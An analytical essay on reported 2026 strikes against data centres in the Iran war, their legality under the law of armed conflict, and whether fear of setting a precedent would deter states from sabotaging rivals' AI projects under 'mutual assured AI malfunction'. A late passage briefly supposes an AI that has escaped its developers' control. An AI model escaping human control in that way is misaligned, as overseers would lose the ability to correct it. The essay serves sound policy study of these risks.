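The first reported attacks on Iranian data centres were on 5 March. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran that day in response to Iran's strikes. Hickey and colleagues repeat the claim, describing it as reported. Neither article names the buildings or quotes an official who gave that reason. The two air forces had already been bombing Tehran for days, so the sites could equally have been on a target list from the start.

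The strike on Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran on 11 March is better documented. The Jerusalem Post reported that the state-run bank pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces and Revolutionary Guards, and was processing them when the attack came. It gave no American or Israeli explanation for the strike, though disrupting the payroll is an obvious one. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the attackers had bombed a bank branch full of employees, and promised retribution.

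Another strike hit a data centre that supports Iran's work on AI, at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes* attributes it to the United States and Israel. Of the sites that either side reportedly hit, this one comes closest to AI infrastructure in the strict sense.

Iran's first strikes on data centres came four days before the earliest reported attack on an Iranian data centre, so they were not a response to an attack of the same kind.

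### Iran's later claims

Around the time of the Bank Sepah strike, Iranian media published a list of "Iran's new targets" that covered offices and cloud facilities of Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle in Israel and the Gulf, according to W.Media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran*. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards threatened a longer list of American companies. Ynetnews' *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants* counted eighteen and reported that the Guards called the coming attacks a response to assassinations in Iran.

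The next day a drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, the *Financial Times* reported. Amazon declined to comment (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). But there is good evidence for the attack, because Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that its crews had gone to a fire at the facility after Iranian strikes (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). The Guards called it their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026), although they had already claimed the strikes of 1 March.

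On 2 April the Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai in response to an attempted assassination. Oracle and the local authorities denied it, according to Statement's *Middle East*. Both had commercial reasons to play down an attack, but without their confirmation only Iran's word supports the claim.

A few days later Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and Nvidia. Fighting resumed in July, and on 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), which also mentions the Stargate threat. The Guards called this retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant in southwestern Iran. Bahrain, the United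 States and Amazon did not respond, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

The last claim came on 24 July, when the Guards said they had destroyed a building at Amazon's data centre in Bahrain and that it had played an important part in gathering intelligence for the American military. Sigmalive's *Φρουροί Επανάστασης* (2026), a Cypriot report, found no comment from Amazon or Bahrain and noted that a similar earlier Iranian claim was also unconfirmed.

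The Bahrain site had already been offline for months by July, so its condition can't show whether the July attacks happened. In September AWS traced the disruption to March and did not mention July. But InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that AWS also said the damage in Bahrain extended across several availability zones, which are separate groups of buildings meant to back one another up. A single drone landing near one facility on 1 March would hardly explain that much damage, so later attacks probably contributed, though AWS has not said which ones.

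Iran's stated reasons changed over these months. In March it cited what the data centres did for the enemy. From April it mostly cited the enemy's attacks on Iran, naming assassinations and the bombing of a power plant. It did not name the loss of its own data centres. By July it was using both arguments within the same week.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governed all these attacks. Iran's bombardment started an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain even if neither had been fighting Iran before, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. The law applied equally to both sides, regardless of which had the right to use force.

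An attacker may aim only at military objectives. The accepted definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but customary law contains the same definition. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make "an effective contribution to military action", and destroying or capturing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either requirement is civilian.

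A data centre that stores intelligence, supports military planning or runs AI for the armed forces would easily pass the first part. A contract between its owner and a military is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the military, now or in the future. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but this does not make every Amazon building a target. According to Just Security's analysis, having once trained a model that soldiers now use is not enough either, because destroying the data centre would no longer take the model away from them.

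That limit could matter a good deal for AI companies. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during the campaign against Iran, and it presumably ran in Amazon's data centres. It probably did not run in the ones in the Gulf, since the Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. Just Security does note that a military might want computing power nearby because data takes time to travel. No public evidence shows that any military used the sites Iran hit.

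An attacker that doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. Iran's first explanation, that it struck the data centres to find out what they did, is therefore almost an admission that it broke the law, because a state must find out what a building does before bombing it. If Iran had no better information than the public did, the March strikes were unlawful. Moffet and Travers go further and call them likely war crimes, which is harder to show because it depends on what the people who ordered the strikes knew and intended.

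The Bank Sepah strike raises a different problem, because paying soldiers contributes to the fighting only indirectly. Under American doctrine, objects that sustain an enemy's war effort can be targets, and the United States bombed Islamic State's stores of cash on that basis. Many other governments and lawyers want a closer link to combat. Under the broader American view, a bank that handles American troops' pay could also be a target.

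### Civilian and military data in one building

Cloud companies often keep military and civilian data on the same machines and separate the two only by software. They don't publish client lists, and they move work between sites to keep services running. RUSI concludes that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a given data centre, or how much.

Once a military uses part of a data centre in a way that meets the definition of a military objective, the whole building becomes one. Even if an attacker knows about that use, the attack must be proportionate, meaning that the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts as part of that harm.

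The United States and Israel say that an attacker judging whether a strike is proportionate need not count damage to the civilian parts of a building used for military operations, at least where it cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says that the attacker must count it. On the American view, if Iran's enemies had used the Amazon sites for operations against it, Iran could have ignored the loss of every bank's servers in the building. It would have had to count only harm to people inside and nearby, other damage in the neighbourhood, and any deaths, injuries or physical damage that it expected the outage to cause. The American view would protect data centres less than the ICRC's would, and the United States has more large commercial data centres than any other country.

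If a military keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one copy achieves little. According to Just Security, the attack would still offer a definite military advantage, but a small one, so less civilian harm would be enough to make it unlawful. A site where the military runs AI on many advanced chips would be worth more to an attacker, because computing power is harder to replace than a copy of a file.

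Moffet and Travers want states to keep military and civilian data centres physically apart, just as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, doubt that many technology firms can do this now. UNIDIR also worries that a military's data may sit in countries that are not fighting. A belligerent trying to cut its enemy off from the cloud might then attack a neutral state.

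### Reprisals

The judges in the Ahmići trial held that one side's breach of these rules does not free the other to break them. Even if the strike on Bank Sepah was unlawful, that did not give Iran the right to burn down a civilian data centre in Bahrain.

The exception is a belligerent reprisal, a normally unlawful act that a state at war commits to make its enemy obey the law again. Unlike an armed reprisal in peacetime, it can be lawful if it meets strict conditions, which the ICRC's study of customary law sets out. The enemy must have committed a serious violation first, and other means of stopping it must have failed. The state has to give a warning, decide at the highest level of government, keep its response proportionate and end it once the enemy complies. Additional Protocol I bans all reprisals against civilian objects. States outside the treaty, including the three main parties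 to this war, can argue that customary law does not ban them all.

Iran's strikes of 1 March do not fit the category of reprisal. Iran said that the data centres were helping its enemies, which is a claim that they were lawful targets, and a state needs to justify an attack as a reprisal only if the attack would otherwise be unlawful.

The April attack looks more like a reprisal, because Iran warned the companies a day ahead and named a grievance. But many of the assassinations it complained of were killings of commanders in wartime, which probably did not break the law. The July claim has a stronger basis, since the unfinished power station at Darkhovin may well be a civilian object. However, a reprisal must be directed at the state that broke the law, and Bahrain had not bombed Darkhovin. Amazon is American, but its Bahrain site served customers in the region. Iran also did not say that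 it would stop if the United States obeyed the law, and its statements read more like announcements of revenge.

### How often armies repay violations

The law allows very little reciprocity, but armies practise it anyway. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the American political scientist James Morrow studied about fifty wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The data cover nine subjects, including aerial bombing, chemical weapons, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians. For each pair of opposing states, coders used historical accounts to judge how serious and how frequent each side's violations were. Morrow combined these judgments into a four-point scale from full compliance to none.

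Each side's compliance closely tracked the other's. The link was stronger where both had ratified the relevant treaty, which Morrow attributes to the treaty giving them a shared understanding of what counted as a violation. Compliance was worst in the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break the rules whatever their government wants.

Some of this pattern may come from the wars, because a bitter war can make both sides behave badly without either copying the other. Even so, the pattern is much better evidence of reciprocity than a series of speeches, and it suggests that once one side starts hitting data centres, its enemy becomes more likely to do so in the same war. The reported strikes on Tehran would fit that pattern. Morrow's finding about treaties is less encouraging, because none of the three main belligerents had ratified the protocol that defines a military objective,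 and lawyers still disagree about how the definition applies to a cloud provider. Each side could therefore hit a data centre and sincerely deny that it had broken any rule.

Morrow's data cover states already at war with one another, so they can't show whether an attack on one country's data centres makes an unrelated country more likely to attack another country's.

### How other governments reacted

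On 11 March, the day of the Bank Sepah strike, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan. Well over a hundred states co-sponsored the resolution. Thirteen Council members voted in favour and none against. Russia and China abstained, complaining that the text ignored the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

The resolution is strong evidence that governments rejected Iran's reasons for bombing its neighbours, but much weaker evidence of what they think about data centres. It deplored attacks on civilian objects, but it dealt with the whole bombardment, which also hit homes, airports and energy facilities. A state could support it without having a view on when a cloud provider becomes a target. The resolution also predates the April attacks and the July claims.

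The Council adopted nothing similar about the strikes on Tehran, and the United States could have vetoed any draft resolution. A government alleging double standards can therefore point out that the Council condemned one side's bombing but not the other's.

### What a peacetime attacker could borrow

RUSI expects others to attack data centres as Iran did. This is very likely in wartime, though Iran's example may not be the main reason. Armed forces increasingly depend on commercial clouds, and data centres are large, hard to hide and designed to survive storms and power cuts rather than missiles. An attacker can nearly always claim that a data centre was helping the enemy's military, because the biggest cloud companies all have military customers and outsiders can seldom check which building serves which customer.

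A state that wanted to stop a rival from building dangerous AI would need a different argument from Iran's. Iran claimed that the Amazon sites were helping forces that were already attacking it, not that a state may destroy a data centre because of what somebody might develop there in a few years. The United States and Israel did not defend their strikes on Tehran's data centres on that second ground either, although their wider case against Iran relied heavily on a future nuclear danger. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, these attacks do not support a right to destroy data centres to prevent future AI development, because no state has claimed that right.

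The definition of a military objective would not justify a peacetime strike either, because it applies only once a war has begun. Proof that a rival's army relied on a particular data centre would not by itself give a government the right to bomb it.

The attacks of 2026 would be more useful to it as a political precedent. It could say that data centres are now ordinary targets, that both sides in the Iran war hit them, and that the United States and Israel reportedly bombed one that a university used for AI. American officials would reply, correctly, that these attacks happened during a war. That reply would be less persuasive to the many governments that thought the war itself was illegal.

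## Whether fear of setting a precedent would deter a strike on AI infrastructure

A state that struck a rival's data centres in peacetime would have to claim a right to destroy AI because of what the AI might become. Other governments could then cite the same claim to justify attacking that state's own data centres, and this risk might deter it from striking.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument for such attacks is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The paper argues that the first state to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) might be able to dominate every other state, and that losing control of it would endanger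 everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that rises from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or power plants to wider hostilities. They call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" but expect some leaders to consider them if milder measures fail. They want rival states to agree on the ladder in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that would distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

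Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They also recommend that states preserve this mutual vulnerability until they can agree on something safer.

### A rule that applies first to the leader

If the United States announced that a state may strike a rival close to AI dominance, the announcement would do more to justify an attack on American data centres than on Chinese ones, because the country closest to dominance would probably be the United States. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025.

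Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a state that strikes a rival's AI infrastructure could be struck in turn. They write that a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and in their view this shared exposure would stop everyone from racing. The exposure is a problem only for a government that wants to use the precedent against others and keep its own lead.

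A state that is behind in AI has less to fear from a precedent for attacking the leader, unless its own strike puts it in the lead. If China disabled the leading American projects, it might become the leader and be exposed to the precedent it had just set. A state with no prospect of leading has the least to fear. Russia is the obvious example, and both Delaney and Hendrycks have suggested that its weak position in AI could give it a stronger motive for sabotage or even war.

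### Whether a bid for dominance is aggression

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, that its bid can count as an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

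Current law gives this reply little support. Article 51 requires an armed attack, and AI research is not one. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not answer it in self-defence. China would have the same difficulty justifying a strike on an American project as self-defence.

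Even if states came to treat a bid for dominance as aggression, someone would still have to decide which projects were bids for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. By that reasoning, Russia could call an American project aggression whatever the United States intended, and the right of self-defence would depend on how much the attacking state feared the project.

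Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to adapt. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and say governments may come to accept sabotage once they understand what superintelligence could do. Wildeford and Delaney write that governments now regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as "beyond the pale". Attitudes could change, since states have stretched the meaning of self-defence before. But a government that had come to accept such strikes in general would find it harder to object to a strike on an American target, so the shift that made a first strike easier to defend would also make a second more likely.

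In their third reply, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. This is a poor guide to how the United States would treat China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not bomb nuclear sites in the United States. Iran had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build such weapons, whereas no treaty forbids superintelligence. Governments still dispute whether the strikes on Iran were lawful. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention a closer parallel from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

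### Unclear lines and bad intelligence

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would work. In a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its programme loses essentially what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down.

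Another RAND objection is that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a mistaken strike would also set a broader precedent than a justified one. If other governments excused an attack on a project that turned out to be harmless, the next attacker could defend its strike by showing only that it had feared the target.

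Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A leading state can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They also argue that some ambiguity helps deterrence, because a rival can't tell how far it may safely go. But ambiguity also makes the precedent harder to contain, because a vague rule would cover more of the attacker's own data centres than a precise one would.

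### Delaney's estimates

Delaney later put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case of an American lead and a Chinese response, and gives three estimates:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months
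- if both of these happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that the whole process slows AI development by six months or more. The first two imply a 42 per cent chance of effective Chinese sabotage, but that includes every means from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, and Delaney thinks the more severe measures are much less likely. Neither figure is therefore the chance of an open strike. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and Delaney acknowledges that they affect one another, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate.

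Delaney gives four reasons why China might hold back: fear of escalation, confidence that it could catch up, the lack of clear red lines, and current norms against physical attacks on civilian AI projects. Delaney does not list the fear that a strike would set a precedent for attacks on China's own data centres. The point about norms comes closest, but it concerns what China's leaders would be willing to do, not what others might do to China afterwards.

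### A model of the precedent cost

A simple model helps show when fear of setting a precedent would matter. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *p* that someone will strike its AI infrastructure even if the state attacks nobody. If it strikes first and others follow its example, the chance rises to *q*. The state would lose *L* in such an attack.

precedent cost = (*q* − *p*) × *L*

Leaving other costs aside, fear of precedent deters the state if this cost is greater than the gain from striking.

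As an invented example, suppose a state would gain 40 by striking and lose 300 if someone struck it. If its strike raises the chance of an attack on it from 10 to 25 per cent, the precedent adds an expected loss of 0.15 × 300, or 45. That is more than the gain, so the state holds back. If the chance rises only to 12 per cent, the added expected loss is 6 and the state goes ahead. The gain and the added expected loss are equal when the chance rises by just over 13 percentage points.

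A state with few data centres has less to lose from a precedent for striking them. If an attack would do it a tenth as much damage as it would do a state with many, even a larger rise in the chance of attack would barely matter to it.

| Precedent cost, against a gain of 40 | Chance rises from 10% to 25% | Chance rises from 10% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Many data centres (loss of 300) | 45 | 6 |
| Few data centres (loss of 30) | 4.5 | 0.6 |

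The United States, with its many data centres, should therefore worry most about the precedent its own strikes would set. A country with few data centres may still depend on those abroad, in which case the table understates its loss. The deterrent also depends on how likely a country already is to be attacked. Iran was already under bombardment when it hit data centres in the Gulf, so setting a precedent could hardly have put it in much more danger.

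The model is weakest on the size of the rise, which nobody can measure. The record of imitation suggests it would usually be small, because governments have often borrowed one another's arguments but seldom gone to war because of them. Few states could carry out a serious attack on data centres in the United States or China, and those that could would have strong reasons of their own for or against it. A first peacetime strike might have more effect than later ones, since it would show how the world reacts. Even so, a rise of 2 points seems more plausible than one of 15.

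Some leaders may be deterred because they fear imitation more than the record warrants. American officials worried openly about setting a precedent in Kosovo and with drone strikes, yet they used force anyway and chose their justifications carefully. But this evidence is skewed toward cases in which states used force, because an attack that a government abandoned for fear of setting a precedent would probably have left no public trace.

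### Fear of retaliation

The attacked state can retaliate without citing a precedent, so the model needs a separate term for retaliation. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the victim will retaliate and do damage worth 300, the attacker's expected loss is 150. Adding 6 for the precedent brings the total to 156, so nearly all of the deterrence comes from the victim's ability to retaliate.

The risk of retaliation depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker and is strong enough to respond, while the risk of setting a precedent depends on what other governments learn about the attack and how they judge it. A victim that privately traces a secret attack may retaliate even though other governments have no public example to cite. An open attack on a weak state gives them one but carries little risk of retaliation.

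Most of the debate about MAIM is about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that adversaries may think the risk of sabotaging US AI infrastructure is acceptable because the United States has not said how it would respond. It recommends that the government decide on a set of responses and make part of it public. That would make adversaries more afraid of retaliation, but it would not change their fear of setting a precedent.

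Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it. But they say either country might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

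### When survival seems to be at stake

The model's gain of 40 could describe a government that still doubts the danger from a rival's AI project. Suppose it values avoiding foreign domination at 1,000, thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination, and gives a strike a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. The gain is then 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 40. If the government's estimate of the danger rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the gain becomes 200. Fear of precedent would then deter the government only if striking raised its own risk of being attacked by 67 percentage points, which is hardly credible.

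Concern about precedent is therefore most likely to restrain a government that is only moderately alarmed. MAIM assumes that governments believe their survival is at stake, and the model suggests that precedent would do little to restrain such governments.

It might not hold back a state that expected to win the race, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race to human-level AI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize *V* exceeds a threshold:

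*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can reply, *D* is the damage from its reply, and *I* is a fixed cost. If *D* is 300 and *I* is zero, a state with an even chance of success needs a prize of 300, while one with a 90 per cent chance needs only about 33. The enemy's ability to reply makes attacking unattractive. In the model, the winner of the AI race dominates everyone else so completely that no reply is possible. A state that expected to be in that position soon after disabling its rival would have no reason to worry about setting a precedent, because nobody could follow it.

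Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever give one state that much power. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear forces could probably survive an AI-assisted attack, and that China might stay close behind by stealing American models. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, but stress that a rival might act on the fear of it anyway. They also note that forecasts of preventive conflict vary widely, and that Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider it most likely.

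Patell and Guest would rather reduce the rival's fear. If the United States could convince China that it would never use AI to destroy the Chinese state, China would gain less by striking. But a promise that binds the United States now may mean little once it has become far more powerful. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise consider preventive war particularly plausible where a rival can't credibly commit in advance. Still, Patell and Guest think a partly convincing promise might be enough if the other side was unsure about the danger to begin with.

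Other proposals would make attacks less damaging. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience reduces what an attacker can gain, but a country that protected its own data centres while its rivals' remained exposed would have less reason to worry about setting a precedent. In the model, if a state cuts its own loss from 300 to 100, a 15-point rise in the chance of being attacked adds only 15 to its expected loss, and fear of precedent no longer outweighs a gain of 40.

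### Sabotage below the threshold of force

A state that wants to avoid setting a precedent could act in secret or keep the damage below the level the law treats as force. Corn and Jensen think most cyber sabotage of a rival's AI, including interference with its data, would not amount to a use of force. If so, the attacker would not need to claim self-defence.

International law also bars states from intervening by coercion in matters it leaves to each state to decide. In the Lieber Institute piece, Corn and Jensen say that sabotage could break this rule if its purpose was to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected right. They think the answer would depend on the facts of each case, since there is little or no state practice to go on. They conclude that some carefully limited operations would break no rule of international law.

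They were asking what the United States could do to China, but the law they describe would let China do the same to American companies. Precedent is also a weak restraint here because states already sabotage one another's computer systems. Delaney calls cyberattacks "already normalized". One more operation would add little to an already high risk, and the victim would probably lose less than it would in a bombing.

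Secrecy also limits an operation's weight as a legal precedent, but it is less effective at preventing a political one. In 2010 a computer program called Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, reportedly as part of an American and Israeli operation. Many lawyers have argued that this was a use of force, though Corn and Jensen found that no state had said so. Neither government offered a legal justification that others could adopt. Yet a draft treaty on superintelligence now lists Stuxnet among its precedents for action against dangerous AI projects.

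MAIM itself can't remain entirely secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out a particular act of sabotage. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to act "must be common knowledge", or the threat will deter nobody. A government that announces when it would sabotage foreign AI projects, and says it has a right to, is making a public claim that other states can repeat. Threatening to bomb those projects may itself break the UN Charter.

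Covert measures may also stop working if AI companies improve their defences. States would then have to choose between attacking openly and not attacking at all. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, because rivals who can still monitor a project and disrupt it remotely are less likely to bomb it.

### Calling the case unique

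A state that attacked openly could claim that its target was unlike any other, as NATO's members said of Kosovo. Superintelligence seems well suited to this claim, since nobody has built it before and the attacker could say the danger had no parallel.

But the danger MAIM describes comes from one state being ahead of all the others, and some state will always be ahead. If China disabled an American project on the ground that it threatened every other country, Russia could use the same argument to justify disabling the Chinese project that then took the lead. Each government would describe its own programme as defensive and accuse its rival of seeking dominance.

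The attacker could narrow its claim to projects that had started an intelligence recursion. This would exclude most data centres, but it might not exclude the attacker's own. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote the heads of two American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, on its advantages. If the American government struck a Chinese project on this ground, its justification would also apply to what its own industry hoped to do.

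If a state justified a strike on the grounds that an AI had already escaped its developers' control, the precedent would be easier to limit. Such an AI would threaten the country that built it as well as everyone else, so many governments could accept the precedent without exposing their ordinary AI projects to attack. But this justification would not cover the case MAIM mainly concerns, in which the rival still controls its AI.

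### A treaty that permits strikes

States could also agree on the rule before anyone uses it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above a fixed amount of computing, monitors large groups of AI chips and restricts some research.

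Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence in breach of these limits. The actions could include sabotage and military force. The article has several safeguards against misuse:

- Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
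- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- Members may not use it as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims.
- The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
- An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, reviews every action. If it finds misuse, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

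In return, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

A rule allowing strikes only on states that broke an agreed limit on computing would deal with the reciprocity problem better than secrecy or a claim of uniqueness does, because it would not apply to a state merely for being ahead. A member that kept to the limit could support action against a violator without doing much to justify an attack on itself. A breach of the limit would also be easier to recognise than a bid for dominance. However, the leader would have to stop advancing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for that.

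The safeguards are weakest when the two main members, the United States and China, disagree. Any member may act on its own reading of the evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The draft requires consensus in the council for surprise inspections and amendments. If findings of misuse also needed consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, much as permanent members of the UN Security Council can now. The promise not to retaliate covers only proper actions, and a government whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably call the action improper. Scher and colleagues accept that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary.

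For countries outside the treaty, the legal position would hardly change. A treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting agreement. The draft therefore relies on Article 51, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member and that self-defence may require acting first. A lone attacker would make the same disputed claim. The claim would carry more weight if many states had signed the treaty, especially states whose own projects it exposed to attack, and under *Nicaragua* such support could help to change customary law. Without that change, a state could still lawfully attack an outsider only with the Security Council's approval or in response to an armed attack.

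States that leave would be in a similar position, because under Article XV a former member remains subject to Protective Actions. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not involve an attack. The draft's precedents for military action include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025, both of which many governments considered illegal.
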